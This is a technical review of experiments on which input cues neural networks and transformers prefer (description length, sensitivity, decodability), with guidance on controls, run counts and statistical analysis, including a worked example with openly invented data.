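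This score is a property of the grammar, so it does not depend on how quickly a transformer learns. It does depend on the training sentences, since a grammar that describes a varied set of sentences compactly may be needlessly long for a small set. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) also found that the training data determine which rule transformers learn. They learned the hierarchical rule when many training sentences had one clause embedded in the middle of another, and the linear rule when clauses mostly followed one after another. With a mixture, behaviour on the conflict sentences was often unstable during training, and it stabilised only in runs where the model fully adopted one rule.

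### Predicting when a network will switch cues

Marty and colleagues tested a more precise prediction than which cue wins. If a network minimises the total bits for its rule and its corrections, a simple but unreliable cue should win with little data and lose once the cost of its errors exceeds the extra bits for the better rule. The switch should come at

N = (extra bits to state the better rule) ÷ (bits per label it saves)

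The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. Each image could carry three cues: the shape of the digit, its colour, and a watermark, which was a column of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge.

In one experiment, the digit always predicted the label correctly, the colour did so 75% of the time, and the watermark was absent. Correcting the colour rule's errors takes 0.81 bits per label. If the digit rule took 1,000 bits more to state than the colour rule, the networks should switch from colour to digit at about 1,230 training images (1,000 ÷ 0.81). The networks did rely on colour when the training set was small and on the digit when it was large.

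The watermark is a less direct cue because a network has to combine it with colour. Marty and colleagues divided the images into two equal groups. Green meant a low digit and red a high one in the first group, and the meanings were reversed in the second, so colour alone was useless. Each group had its own bank of K random watermarks, so a network could identify the group from the watermark and then read the colour correctly. This rule always gave the right label, while the digit gave it only 85% of the time. The networks relied on the digit, the cue a person would use, when they had moderate amounts of data, but switched to the watermark when they had large amounts.

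The size of the watermark bank controls the rule's complexity, because a network must memorise 2K patterns to use it. Marty and colleagues varied K from 1 to 100, along with the reliability of the cues. They trained new networks on training sets of different sizes, then shuffled one cue at a time among the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. They took the switching point to be the training-set size at which shuffling one cue began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across all the settings, predicted and observed switching points were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks changed cues gradually, whereas the theory predicts a jump.

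Part of this agreement comes from varying the reliability of the cues, whose effects many theories would predict equally well. The settings that vary K are more informative about complexity, but they do not separate description length from its rivals. With one watermark per group, the rule is already an XOR of colour and group, and as K grows, the group itself becomes harder to compute. A thresholded weighted sum of 32 pixels can usually separate at most about 66 random patterns, or 33 per group. Marty and colleagues used a bank of 50 in their main watermark experiment, which is well past that point. A larger bank therefore makes the cue longer to describe, but also less linear and probably harder to decode.

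#### Code lengths from cues learned alone

The code lengths in this experiment come from training the same type of network on each cue by itself, so the reasoning may again be circular, with "short to describe" meaning only "quick to learn".

The code lengths contain no information about what happens when digit and watermark appear together, yet they predicted the outcome of the competition between the two and the amount of data at which that outcome would change. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's code lengths cannot provide such a prediction, because they come from networks that have already seen the ambiguous examples.

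The reply does not show that networks minimise description length, because a network might simply use whichever cue currently gives it the best predictions at each training-set size. The two explanations give different switching points. Marty and colleagues also count partly learned rules as candidates. Their formulas imply that the best version of a cue's rule after N examples is the one a network reaches by training on N examples, and that its total description length is the loss summed over all N. Under their theory, the choice of cue therefore depends on accumulated losses, while under the simpler explanation it depends on current losses.

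Suppose a network learns colour immediately, with a constant loss of 0.81 bits per label, while its loss on the digit falls linearly from 1 bit to 0 over the first 1,000 examples. The digit's current loss drops below colour's after about 190 examples, but its accumulated loss stays higher until about 380, when its average loss so far drops below 0.81 bits. Description length therefore predicts a switch from colour to the digit after twice as many examples as current loss does.

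The correlation of 0.976 does not distinguish between the two ideas, because halving every prediction would leave it unchanged. The predicted and observed points are also nearly equal, which is more informative and favours accumulated loss, provided the real learning curves resemble the invented one. Marty and colleagues already have the learning curve for each cue, so they could calculate both predictions without training another network. However, they tested only small fully connected networks, and on Zhou and colleagues' AND task such networks follow different rules from transformers.

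## Experiments that test for a preference for low sensitivity

Several groups report that transformers favour functions with low average sensitivity, whose output seldom changes when one input bit changes. Most of this evidence comes from measuring the sensitivity of whatever function a network computes. Two experiments instead set a less sensitive rule against a more sensitive one, but in both, the less sensitive rule is also easier to read from the input.

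### Sensitivity of random and trained networks

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* compares transformers with LSTMs before and after training. To compare untrained networks, the researchers gave them random weights and measured sensitivity as the share of single-bit flips in 20-bit strings that changed the output. If every possible function were equally likely, this share would be close to 0.5. With weights drawn uniformly from −10 to 10, the transformers were much less sensitive than the LSTMs. With the usual, smaller initial weights, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

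If someone draws networks at random and keeps only those that fit the training data, the chance of ending up with a particular fitting rule is proportional to how often random networks compute that rule. The researchers cite evidence that ordinary training gives similar chances. If so, which cue a transformer learns in a competing-cue experiment depends on how often random transformers compute each cue. The sensitivity measurements don't give those two frequencies, because they group together all functions of similar sensitivity.

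For the second comparison, the researchers trained both types on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until the networks fitted every label. Sensitivity rose during training but ended lower in the transformers than in the LSTMs. Random labels have no underlying rule, so this experiment measures how a network labels strings it has not seen. As with the cue pairs, the least sensitive way to do that is memorisation, which means giving the same label to every string except the training strings with the other label. Here, that rule has an average sensitivity of practically zero. The transformers' measured sensitivity rose, so they did not learn that rule and they lean toward low sensitivity without minimising it.

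Neither comparison separates sensitivity from rival measures of complexity. An appendix to the paper describes similar experiments with three other measures, but many of the functions that networks compute are simple on every measure.

In the experiments, transformers learned the parity of four bits in strings of 40, even when some of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs fitted the training data but performed at about chance level on new strings. The researchers state that a bias toward low sensitivity does not directly explain this difference. They also found that transformers and LSTMs performed similarly on versions of the tasks with strings of varying length, and that transformers did not consistently end up with low sensitivity on two sets of film reviews.

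### Two rules that fit the same sequences

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, first released as *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (2024). They trained a single attention layer on sequences of tokens (symbols) from two classes. Each class had one marker token and a larger set of common tokens. Each sequence contained copies of its own class's marker, a mixture of common tokens, most of them from its own class, and some irrelevant tokens. A network could therefore classify every sequence correctly either by using the marker or by counting the common tokens.

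In one setting, each sequence had three copies of the marker, and the common tokens were split 3–2. Replacing one token cannot reverse the marker rule's output, but it can easily overturn a 3–2 majority. In another setting, each sequence had only one marker and the split was 12–5, so the marker rule was more sensitive. The researchers then replaced the markers in the test sequences with those of the other class to see which rule the network used. Accuracy fell to zero in the first setting and stayed high in the second, so the network had followed the less sensitive rule both times. Four further settings gave the same pattern.

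Vasudeva and colleagues report the sensitivities below. The other scores follow from their recipe for generating the data.

| Score | 3 markers: marker rule | 3–2 split: common-token rule | 1 marker: marker rule | 12–5 split: common-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity per token | 0 | 0.288 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Linear in the token counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tokens the rule must name | 2 | 32 | 2 | 40 |
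| Strength in a simple linear readout | 9 | 0.06 | 1 | 2.45 |
| Network followed it | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The experiment is good evidence that program length does not explain which rule the network prefers. The marker rule refers to only two tokens in both settings and the other rule refers to dozens, yet the network dropped the marker rule when there was only one marker. Linearity cannot explain the switch either, because both rules are linear.

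Decodability can explain the network's choices. Suppose attention is spread evenly over the sequence, and a readout weights each token by how much more often it appears in one class than in the other. With three markers, the marker's weight is 3, and its three copies contribute 3 × 3 = 9. Each of the 16 common tokens in a class has a weight of 1/16, so a lead of one token contributes 1 × 1/16, or about 0.06. In the other setting, the marker contributes 1, while a lead of seven, with 20 common tokens per class, contributes 7 × 7/20 = 2.45. In five of the six settings, the rule the network chose contributes more to the readout. In the sixth, where the split was 19–13 with 36 common tokens per class, both rules contribute 1.

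As with amplified shortcuts, extra copies make a cue both less sensitive and easier to read. A small change to the recipe would separate these effects. With one marker, 20 common tokens per class and a 10–7 split, no single replacement can overturn the common-token majority, so a preference for low sensitivity predicts that the network will learn the majority rule. The readout gives the majority rule only 3 × 3/20 = 0.45, against 1 for the marker, so decodability predicts that the network will learn the marker, as does program length.

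Vasudeva and colleagues also prove a result about transformers with simplified attention, using the kernel approximation described earlier. The kernel favours products of fewer bits, at least weakly, but the proof only compares products whose sizes are both even or both odd. It therefore doesn't rank a single bit against an XOR, and makes no prediction for Pair 1. The preference it does show is for low polynomial degree as much as for low sensitivity.

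### Adding a reward for sensitivity

Peters and colleagues changed the training objective by adding noise to the inputs. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped some of the string's bits at random before giving it to the network. The rule that best predicts the labels from noisy strings can differ from the rule that produced them, and it is usually less sensitive. Across 3,200 random functions of a few bits, transformers tended to do worse at recovering the original rule the more its sensitivity exceeded that of the best predictor. But the best predictor's advantage in accuracy also grew with this gap, and that alone could explain why the transformers favored it.

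To remove that explanation, the researchers searched for a function where the two rules were almost equally accurate. The function they chose depends on eight bits of a 14-bit string and equals 1 when exactly three or four of those eight are on. The noise flips each bit with 20% probability. If two of the eight bits are on after the noise, the chance that three or four were on before it is 51.8%, so the best guess is 1, although the target rule gives 0. For every other count, the best guess agrees with the target. The competing rule, which the researchers call a trap, is therefore "two, three or four are on".

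These scores follow from the two rules and the noise rate:

| Score | Target (3 or 4 on) | Trap (2, 3 or 4 on) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy strings | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy on clean strings | 100% | 89.1% |
| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Best accuracy of one cut-off on the number of bits on | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Variance explained by single bits | 10% | 40% |
| Polynomial degree | 8 | 8 |
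| Numbers needed to state the rule | 2 | 2 |

The transformers moved toward the trap. LSTMs also failed, but by memorising the noisy training strings. The transformers learned the target after a term of the right strength was added to their training objective.

In their account of the experiment, Peters and colleagues subtract a multiple of the network's average sensitivity from the loss, which rewards sensitivity. Their abstract instead describes this term as a penalty on high-sensitivity solutions. Only a reward makes sense here, because the target is the more sensitive rule.

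This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation because the data, the noise and the type of network stayed the same, so they can't explain why the learned rule changed. The result also shows that the transformers could learn the target, and that intervening on sensitivity was enough to make them do so.

The experiment doesn't show that the transformers first settled on the trap because of its low sensitivity. The trap is also closer to linear and better predicted by single bits, which makes it easier to decode. Transformers that had settled on it for either of those reasons might still have left it once the objective rewarded higher sensitivity. Description length and polynomial degree are weaker explanations, since both rate the two rules as equal. But average sensitivity equals the weighted average degree of a polynomial's terms, so any reward for one also rewards the other, and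 no experiment of this kind can separate those two explanations.

The reward also worked only over a narrow range of strengths. One likely reason is that a strong reward favours rules more sensitive than the target, such as the parity of all eight bits, which has a sensitivity of 8. In a second task, the majority of four bits in 30-bit strings, the noisy predictor was much more accurate than the target, and transformers usually failed to learn the target at any strength tried.

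A useful comparison would be a second term that rewards the target for its weaker correlation with single bits while keeping sensitivity as constant as possible. If that term had the same effect on the transformers, the original result would provide little evidence about sensitivity in particular.

Vasudeva and colleagues instead trained image classifiers to be less sensitive, and the classifiers became more robust to corrupted images. This links sensitivity to robustness, but it does not show which cue a network prefers, because the classifiers did not have two known rules to choose between.

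### Versions of sensitivity that disagree

Results can depend on which version of sensitivity is measured, though the discussion so far has treated it as a single measure. For images, Vasudeva and colleagues add noise to one patch at a time and count how often the classifier's answer changes. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored 0.0827 and a vision transformer 0.0050, a 17-fold difference. When they spread weaker noise over the whole image instead, the scores were 0.0172 and 0.0082, only about a twofold difference. They prefer the patch version because it distinguishes transformers more clearly from other networks. That is a poor reason to choose it when testing whether transformers are unusually insensitive, particularly because a vision transformer processes images in patches.

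*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that a transformer that computes a function with high average sensitivity on long strings must be brittle, meaning that tiny random changes to its weights substantially alter its answers. For a sufficiently wide network, the average squared change is at least roughly the function's average sensitivity divided by the length of the string. This ratio is 1 at every length for the parity of all the bits. For the majority of all the bits, it shrinks toward zero as strings get longer, and it shrinks faster still for copying the first bit. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will have difficulty with parity but not with the other two functions.

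*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* examines sensitivity at individual inputs instead of averaging it. It proves that on long enough strings, a transformer with random weights almost surely has many inputs of zero sensitivity, where no single flip changes the answer. A function chosen at random from all possible functions would have only about one such input on average, so the result reflects a bias of transformers, not just which functions are common.

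Copying the first bit has no inputs of zero sensitivity, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. Random transformers therefore almost surely fail to compute it once strings are long enough. Majority has plenty of such inputs, since one flip matters only when the vote is nearly even. The figures for strings of 100 bits show how far the versions differ:

| Rule | Average sensitivity | Maximum | Minimum | Inputs with zero sensitivity | Trained transformers |
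|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | Learned it |
| Majority of all bits | 8.0 | 51 | 0 | 84% | Learned it |
| Parity of all bits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% | Failed |

The first bit is the simplest of the three rules by average or maximum sensitivity, but majority is the simplest by the share of inputs with zero sensitivity. The first bit is no better than parity on that last measure.

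The last column comes from the same paper, which trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. Every one learned the first bit and majority perfectly. This result is compatible with both accounts, even though it appears to favour average sensitivity, because the theorem does not apply to strings this short. The theorem guarantees at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) inputs of zero sensitivity, where N is the length of the string, D the width of the network and L its number of layers. For a network with two layers and a width of 128, that is N^26.75. At 100 bits this exceeds the number of possible strings, and it continues to do so until strings are a little over 200 bits long. The experiment would need much longer strings to distinguish the two accounts.

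The contrast between the first bit and majority is uncertain even on long strings. It is only a conjecture that majority occupies a non-negligible region of the possible weights. The theorem also assumes that the small constant that prevents division by zero in the network's normalisation step is exactly zero. Practical networks set it slightly above zero, and the paper proves that any transformer with fixed weights then eventually fails on every non-constant function, including majority.

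The predictions for the cue pairs designed earlier depend on which version of sensitivity is used. Average sensitivity favours XOR over the majority of nine in Pair 1, and the four-bit table over the majority of 15 in Pair 2. Ranking cues by their share of zero-sensitivity inputs favours the majority in both pairs, because that share is 51% for the majority of nine, 61% for the majority of 15, and zero for XOR and the table. Ranking by linearity gives the same two predictions. The third pair would not separate linearity from the zero-sensitivity share either, because both favour the majority of three over XOR.

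Pairing the first bit of a 100-bit string with the majority of the other 99 bits is an easy way to test the two versions directly against each other. A preference for low average sensitivity predicts that the network will use the first bit, whose average sensitivity is 1 against 8.0 for the majority, while a preference for a large share of inputs with zero sensitivity predicts the majority, where that share is 84% against 0% for the first bit. Both cues are linearly separable, and describing either one requires naming just one position, so linearity and description length do little to predict the result.

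The researcher still needs to check decodability. An untrained transformer with small weights spreads its attention almost evenly over the string, so its internal activity may reflect the number of 1s more strongly than the value of any one bit. If a probe confirms this, the researcher can compensate by raising the amplitude of the first bit, as in the parity pair.

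## Controls, number of runs and reading the outcome

A network may follow the majority in Pair 1 because the majority is simpler in some sense, or for an unrelated reason, such as a few mislabelled examples or a training run that stopped too early. The checks below are in the order a researcher would make them.

### Matching predictivity

With strings of bits, both cues can be perfectly predictive by construction, so the main risks are a programming error or label noise. Even one wrong label matters if the measure is description length. XOR of two bits takes 9.8 fewer bits to state than the majority of nine (17.4 − 7.6), if the names of the two rules are equally long. If XOR gives the wrong label for one of 100,000 training strings, stating which one takes log2 100,000 = 16.6 bits, so the majority then has the shorter total description. If XOR is wrong 1% of the time, corrections add 0.081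 bits per label, and XOR loses its advantage after 9.8 ÷ 0.081 = 121 strings.

The researcher should count each cue's errors on the training sample, separately for each class. If the two cues' error counts differ, the preference between them may change with the amount of data. When both cues are perfect, neither rule saves any bits on corrections, so Marty and colleagues' formula gives no switching point. A switch in a supposedly matched pair is therefore a reason to recount the errors.

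Researchers can rarely match the reliability of two cues exactly in photographs, but they can train a second group of networks on data in which the favoured cue is slightly less reliable than its rival. If the preference reverses, the original result may have come from a small difference in reliability.

### Learning each cue alone

The next step is to train the same type of network on each cue alone, with the same number of examples and training steps. The other cue stays in the input but varies independently of the label. Scimeca and colleagues did something similar to obtain networks that used an unpopular cue. They trained on the full grid of pictures, labelled by that cue, and also used the full grid for the popular cues to keep the amount of data equal.

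If a cue is too hard, accuracy on new inputs will be low, sometimes in only some of the runs. Such partial failure can look like a preference for the other cue. Suppose that networks trained on each cue in Pair 2 alone learn the table in 13 of 20 runs (65%) and the majority in every run. Given both cues, networks with no preference would follow the majority in the 35% of runs where they can't learn the table and in half of the rest, for a total of 67.5%. Even 20 successes in 20 runs don't rule out partial failure, since a cue with a 14% failure rate would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.86^20 = 0.049).

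These runs also show how well a network could do if it used the cue fully. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, standard networks trained on digits paired with photographs did no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph gave the right answer. An activation function chosen to favour photographs raised that score, but it remained below that of a standard network trained with the photograph as the only useful cue. The shortfall was therefore not entirely due to the photographs being hard to classify.

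### Recording which cue comes first

A network that has learned one perfect cue makes almost no errors, so further training does little to teach it another. The network may therefore end up relying on whichever cue it learned first. To check this, the researcher saves copies of the network during training and tests each copy on the conflict inputs.

The most direct evidence on learning order comes from networks that had to learn both cues. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute an easy cue (one bit) and a hard one (a four-bit parity) through separate outputs. When the networks learned both cues together, the easy cue explained over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer and the hard cue about 5%, although accuracy was perfect on both.

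Learning the hard cue first narrowed this gap but did not remove it. The hard cue explained more of the variation at first, but the easy cue soon overtook it. Each condition had ten runs.

Part of the remaining gap came from how the researchers measured it. A network can compute a parity through several intermediate steps, and a regression on the parity's final value misses most of them. When the researchers counted all the variation linked to any pattern of the four bits, the gap disappeared for networks that had learned the hard cue first but stayed large for networks that had learned both cues together.

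*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that learning order explains only part of the gap. It reviews the 2024 experiments for neuroscientists, so it is not an independent replication.

The cues in those experiments did not compete, but in a further test in the 2024 paper they did. The researchers took networks that had already learned both cues and trained new classifiers on their internal activity, with labels that the two cues predicted equally well. When both cues were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them equally. As both became more reliable, the classifiers increasingly favoured the easy one. Because the networks could already compute both cues, the difficulty of learning the rules cannot by itself explain this preference, but how strongly each cue appears in the internal activity can.

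The same test would work for the cue pairs. The researcher first trains a network to report both cues through separate outputs, starting with the majority in half the runs and XOR in the other half, and then trains it on the ambiguous labels. If the training order determines which cue wins, the winner will differ between the two halves.

The order in which a network learns cues doesn't show how strongly it represents each one, so that strength needs to be measured separately. In pictures of single objects, ResNets learned colour first and shape last, yet shape explained more of their internal activity than colour did. Training settings also affect this strength. With the Adam training algorithm and moderate dropout, the fully connected networks ended up representing the hard cue slightly more strongly than the easy cue, which had dominated earlier in training.

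#### Runs that have not settled

The saved copies also show whether a run has settled on a cue. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, which trained 50 networks on each of several mixtures of sentences, accuracy on ordinary test sentences was perfect even in the runs that were unstable on conflict sentences. The paper measures this instability with total variation, the average change in conflict accuracy from one saved copy to the next:

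TV = (1/T) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|

where T is the number of copies and Acc_t is the accuracy of copy t. The training lasted 300,000 steps with a copy every 2,000, so T was about 150. A run that switches once from 0% to 100% has a TV of 1/150 = 0.007, while one that alternates between 20% and 80% has a TV of about 0.6. In the question-formation task, every run with a low TV ended at 0% or 100%.

A network can change which cue it relies on late in training, and a run that stops too early will miss this. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, the networks whose activation function favoured photographs still came to rely mainly on the digits if training went on long enough. The researcher should decide in advance when to stop, and continue some runs well past that point.

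### Changing the network and the amount of data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show that the outcome can depend heavily on the network. They trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted both a counting rule (there are as many opening as closing brackets) and a nesting rule (the brackets are properly nested). Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test strings. On strings where the rules disagreed, 61 of the 90 one-layer networks followed the counting rule perfectly, but none of the 90 two-layer networks and only 5 of the 90 three-layer networks did.

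Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, moved one-layer and three-layer networks toward counting but two-layer networks toward nesting. All the LSTMs came closer to nesting. The number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference. The two rules were the same for all the networks, so no score that depends only on the rules can explain the differences. For the cue pairs, a reasonable minimum would be transformers of two different depths, a fully connected network and an LSTM, with each cue's decodability measured again in each network.

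The amount of data should vary too. In Pair 1, memorisation is less sensitive than XOR until the training set has about 105,000 strings, so sizes of 50,000, 150,000 and 450,000 would fall on both sides of that point. Marty and colleagues argue that description length also favours memorisation when data are scarce. A network that has memorised will make mistakes on agreeing inputs left out of training, so its conflict answers are weak evidence about either cue. Larger training sets also need more training steps, and the researcher should repeat the single-cue runs at each size.

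### Counting answers that follow neither cue

With two classes, every answer on a conflict input matches one of the two cues, so a network that uses neither cue will appear to use some of both. With three or more classes, an answer can match neither cue. A network that guesses among three classes will match each cue a third of the time and neither cue a third of the time.

In the bracket experiment, for example, 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay answered "true" if a string began with an opening bracket and "false" otherwise. About 55% of the conflict strings began with a closing bracket, so these networks scored about 55% on them. That score looks like guessing, but the networks gave almost identical answers to one another.

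A search for rules that fit the training data would have missed this shortcut. It labels every positive example correctly but only half of the negative ones, or 75% overall, and the networks did not use it on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suggest that it was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar kinds of input.

The researcher can compare the answers of different runs to check whether they share an unknown rule. On balanced conflict inputs, two runs that guess will agree about 50% of the time, two that follow the same cue will almost always agree, and two that follow opposite cues will almost never agree. If several runs score near 50% on both cues but agree with one another 95% of the time, they share an unknown rule.

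The conflict set also needs some inputs where the first cue gives 1 and the second gives 0, and others where the reverse is true. All the conflict strings in the bracket experiment were "true" by counting and "false" by nesting, so a network that always answered "false" would have seemed to have learned nesting perfectly. The conflict inputs in Pairs 1 and 2 divide equally between the two kinds, so a network that always gives the same answer would score 100% for each cue on one half and 0% on the other.

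### How many runs

Each training run counts as one observation of which cue training favours, even if the network answers all 524,288 conflict inputs, because those answers all come from one set of weights. The researcher classes a run as following a cue if, for example, at least 90% of its conflict answers match that cue, and otherwise as mixed. Averages over runs can mislead, because 25 runs at 0% and 25 at 100% have the same mean as 50 runs at 50%.

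Suppose networks follow the majority in 80% of runs, and the researcher wants to rule out an even split. If the networks had no preference, the binomial distribution gives a 4.1% chance that one cue or the other would win at least 15 of 20 runs, so a result of 15 to 5 is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. If the true preference is 80%, the majority wins at least 15 of the 20 runs 80.4% of the time. Twenty is the smallest number of runs that gives this test 80% power. Detecting a true preference of 70% with the same power would take about 50 runs, and detecting one of 60% would take about 200.

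Smaller experiments can detect only very strong preferences. With ten runs, the number Scimeca and colleagues used, a result must be at least 9 to 1 to pass the test, which would detect an 80% preference only 38% of the time. Ten runs were enough for them to detect the preference for colour because it was nearly total. With five runs or fewer, even a unanimous result fails the test, since five runs would all agree by chance in 2 ÷ 2^5 = 6.3% of experiments.

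*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) illustrates the problem with few runs. Li pretrained small transformers on two artificial datasets. A compression score favoured dataset A in all three runs, but in two of them the networks trained on dataset B did better on a later task. B's lead was −0.6, 24.9 and 47.4 percentage points. Two reversals in three runs are compatible with a true reversal rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

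The experiment compares datasets rather than cues, so it bears only indirectly on cue pairs. Its compression score covered whole sequences, most of which had nothing to do with the later task. When Li made the useful part of the two datasets equally informative, the difference in compression scores remained, but B's average lead shrank from 23.9 points to 0.6. A complexity score for a competing-cue experiment likewise has to describe the cue itself rather than the whole input.

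Each run should have its own starting weights and order of training examples. Li and colleagues found that the two mattered about equally, and that changing either could move conflict accuracy by more than 90 points.

### How many pairs

More runs of Pair 1 make the result for that pair more precise, but they don't show whether it holds for other pairs. Networks might follow the majority of nine because it is linear or because of something peculiar to nine-bit majorities, and repeating the same pair can't distinguish these explanations.

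Suppose that, over many possible pairs, networks follow the linear cue in 70% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points between pairs. The total variance of a single result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, 0.3² = 0.09 comes from differences between pairs and the other 0.12 from differences between runs. If the researcher estimates the average from P pairs with R runs each, the variance of the estimate is

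0.09/P + 0.12/(P × R)

Splitting 200 runs evenly across 20 pairs, instead of using them all on one pair, reduces the variance of the estimate from 0.0906 to 0.0051 and its standard error from 30 to 7 percentage points.

A logistic regression can analyse all the pairs together. Let p be the chance that a run follows the first cue of its pair. The model is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β1d1 + β2d2 + β3d3 + β4d4 + u

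Each d is the difference between the two cues on one measure, and is positive if the first cue is simpler. Each β is the weight networks give to that measure. The term u is a random effect, an unknown amount that differs between pairs but is the same for every run of a pair. The model needs no constant term if the researcher decides at random which cue of each pair to call the first.

Leaving out u would make the results look much more certain than they are. In the example above, the 200 runs of 20 pairs give as much information about the average as 0.21 ÷ 0.0051 = 41 independent runs. If one measure predicts every run correctly, the best-fitting β is infinite, so the researcher has to add a mild penalty on large values of β.

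A new pair must contain a new rule. A fully connected network with random starting weights treats all input positions alike, so moving the majority to nine other bits produces the same pair again. The researcher can instead change the size of the majority, give some bits more votes than others, or use different tables.

### Correlated measures

If two measures usually favour the same cue, the regression has trouble telling their effects apart. When their differences have a correlation of r across pairs, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of

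1 ÷ (1 − r²)

For r = 0.9 the factor is 1 ÷ 0.19 = 5.3, and for r = 0.5 it is 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.3. To match the precision that 20 pairs give with uncorrelated measures, the researcher would need about 105 pairs at r = 0.9 and about 27 at r = 0.5. The measures tend to be highly correlated across pairs chosen by intuition.

In pairs 1 and 2, linearity and sensitivity always favour different cues, so their predictions have a correlation of −1. Networks that follow the majority cue in both pairs may therefore prefer either linear cues or sensitive ones. Decodability and description length are opposed in the same way. Adding the third pair, the majority of three against XOR at amplitude 4, removes these exact oppositions. But each of the three pairs still splits the measures two against two, so the four predictions add up to zero in every pair and the regression cannot estimate all four effects.

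A pair for which every measure gives the same prediction solves this. The following table codes each prediction as +1 if the measure favours the cue named first and −1 if it favours the other.

| Measure | Majority of 9 or XOR | Majority of 15 or table | Majority of 3 or XOR at amplitude 4 | One bit or XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Decodability | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
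| Description length | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average sensitivity | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

For any two rows, the column-by-column products add up to zero, so with equal numbers of pairs of each kind, the four sets of predictions are uncorrelated and all four effects can be estimated. The one-bit pair provides no information if exactly one measure is right and networks always prefer the simpler cue. It is useful if several measures may matter at once, or if networks may prefer the cue that is more complex on some measure. It also provides a check on the code, because something is probably wrong there if networks follow XOR on this pair.

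### What each outcome supports

The table covers the design with only Pairs 1 and 2.

| Result | Counts for | Counts against | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, then majority | Linearity | Low sensitivity and low polynomial degree | Whether networks prefer cues with many inputs of zero sensitivity |
| Majority, then table | Decodability | Program length | Whether networks also learn these two cues faster when alone |
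| XOR, then majority | Program length | Decodability | Whether the second majority still wins when its bits are scattered |
| XOR, then table | Low sensitivity | Linearity | The majority of three against XOR, since low polynomial degree also fits |
| A clear winner in one pair, an even split between runs in the other | Both measures that favoured the winner | The other two measures | A third pair on which the two remaining measures disagree |
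| An even split between runs in both pairs | No measure | A strong effect of any single measure | Whether early chance differences decide each run |
| Mostly mixed runs | A rule that combines the cues, or an unknown rule | Nothing yet | Agreement between runs, and scores by vote margin |
| The winner changes with the type of network | Measures that depend on the network, such as decodability | Any score of the cue alone as the full explanation | Whether decodability changes in the same direction |
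| The winner changes with the amount of data | Explanations based on learning speed or memorisation | Any fixed ranking of the cues | Predictivity, and accuracy on agreeing inputs left out of training |

Under the assumptions used to design the pairs, each of the first four results raises the probability of the measure it favours from 25% to 81%. Twenty unanimous runs of the same pair do not raise it further, because the assumed 10% chance that a network follows the "wrong" cue covers peculiarities of the pair, which all its runs share. Raising the probability further requires more pairs.

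In the fifth result, the two surviving measures always favour opposite cues in the evenly split pair. The even split is consistent with both measures influencing the network about equally, but it could also mean that neither matters for that pair.

### A worked example with invented data

Suppose a researcher trains 20 fully connected networks and 20 transformers on each pair. All the numbers in this example are invented.

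| Network and pair | Learned majority alone | Learned the other cue alone | Followed majority | Followed the other cue | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Pair 1 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Fully connected, Pair 2 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Transformer, Pair 1 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| Transformer, Pair 2 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 17 | 2 | 1 |

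Neither cue has any errors on the training sample. The fully connected networks also pass the other checks, and they follow the majority and then the table, which supports decodability. With four tests, a cautious threshold is 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125. If there is no preference, a result of 18 to 1 has a probability of 0.00008 and a result of 16 to 4 has a probability of 0.012, so both are below the threshold, the second only just.

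The transformers seem to follow XOR and then the majority, which would support program length, but the fourth row is weak evidence of a preference because only 13 of the 20 transformers learned the table alone. Transformers with no preference would follow the majority in 67.5% of runs, and in at least 17 of 20 runs about 7% of the time.

The researcher doubles the number of training steps. All 20 transformers now learn the table when trained on it alone, and in the competition 8 follow the majority, 11 follow the table and 1 is mixed. A split at least that uneven happens 65% of the time by chance. Pair 1 gives the same counts as before, but both measures favour XOR there, so it can't separate them. The measures favour opposite cues in Pair 2, and once the transformers can learn the table reliably, the results no longer support program length over sensitivity.

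Whether the preference for XOR passes the threshold depends on how the researcher counts the two mixed runs. Without them, the split is 15 to 3, which has a probability of 0.008 and passes. Counting them against XOR makes it 15 to 5, which has a probability of 0.041 and does not pass. The two runs agree with each other on 97% of conflict inputs, so their answers are not random. Scores by vote margin show that both follow XOR when the vote is 5–4 and the majority when the margin is wider. The researcher can reasonably leave them out, but should report both results.

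If the preference holds, the winner of Pair 1 depends on the type of network. Linearity, program length and sensitivity each rank the two cues the same way for both types, so none of them can explain both results. Decodability could explain them if XOR were easier than the majority to decode from an untrained transformer. The researcher's probe gives an R² of 0.48 for the majority and 0.22 for XOR, so decodability predicts the wrong winner for the transformers.

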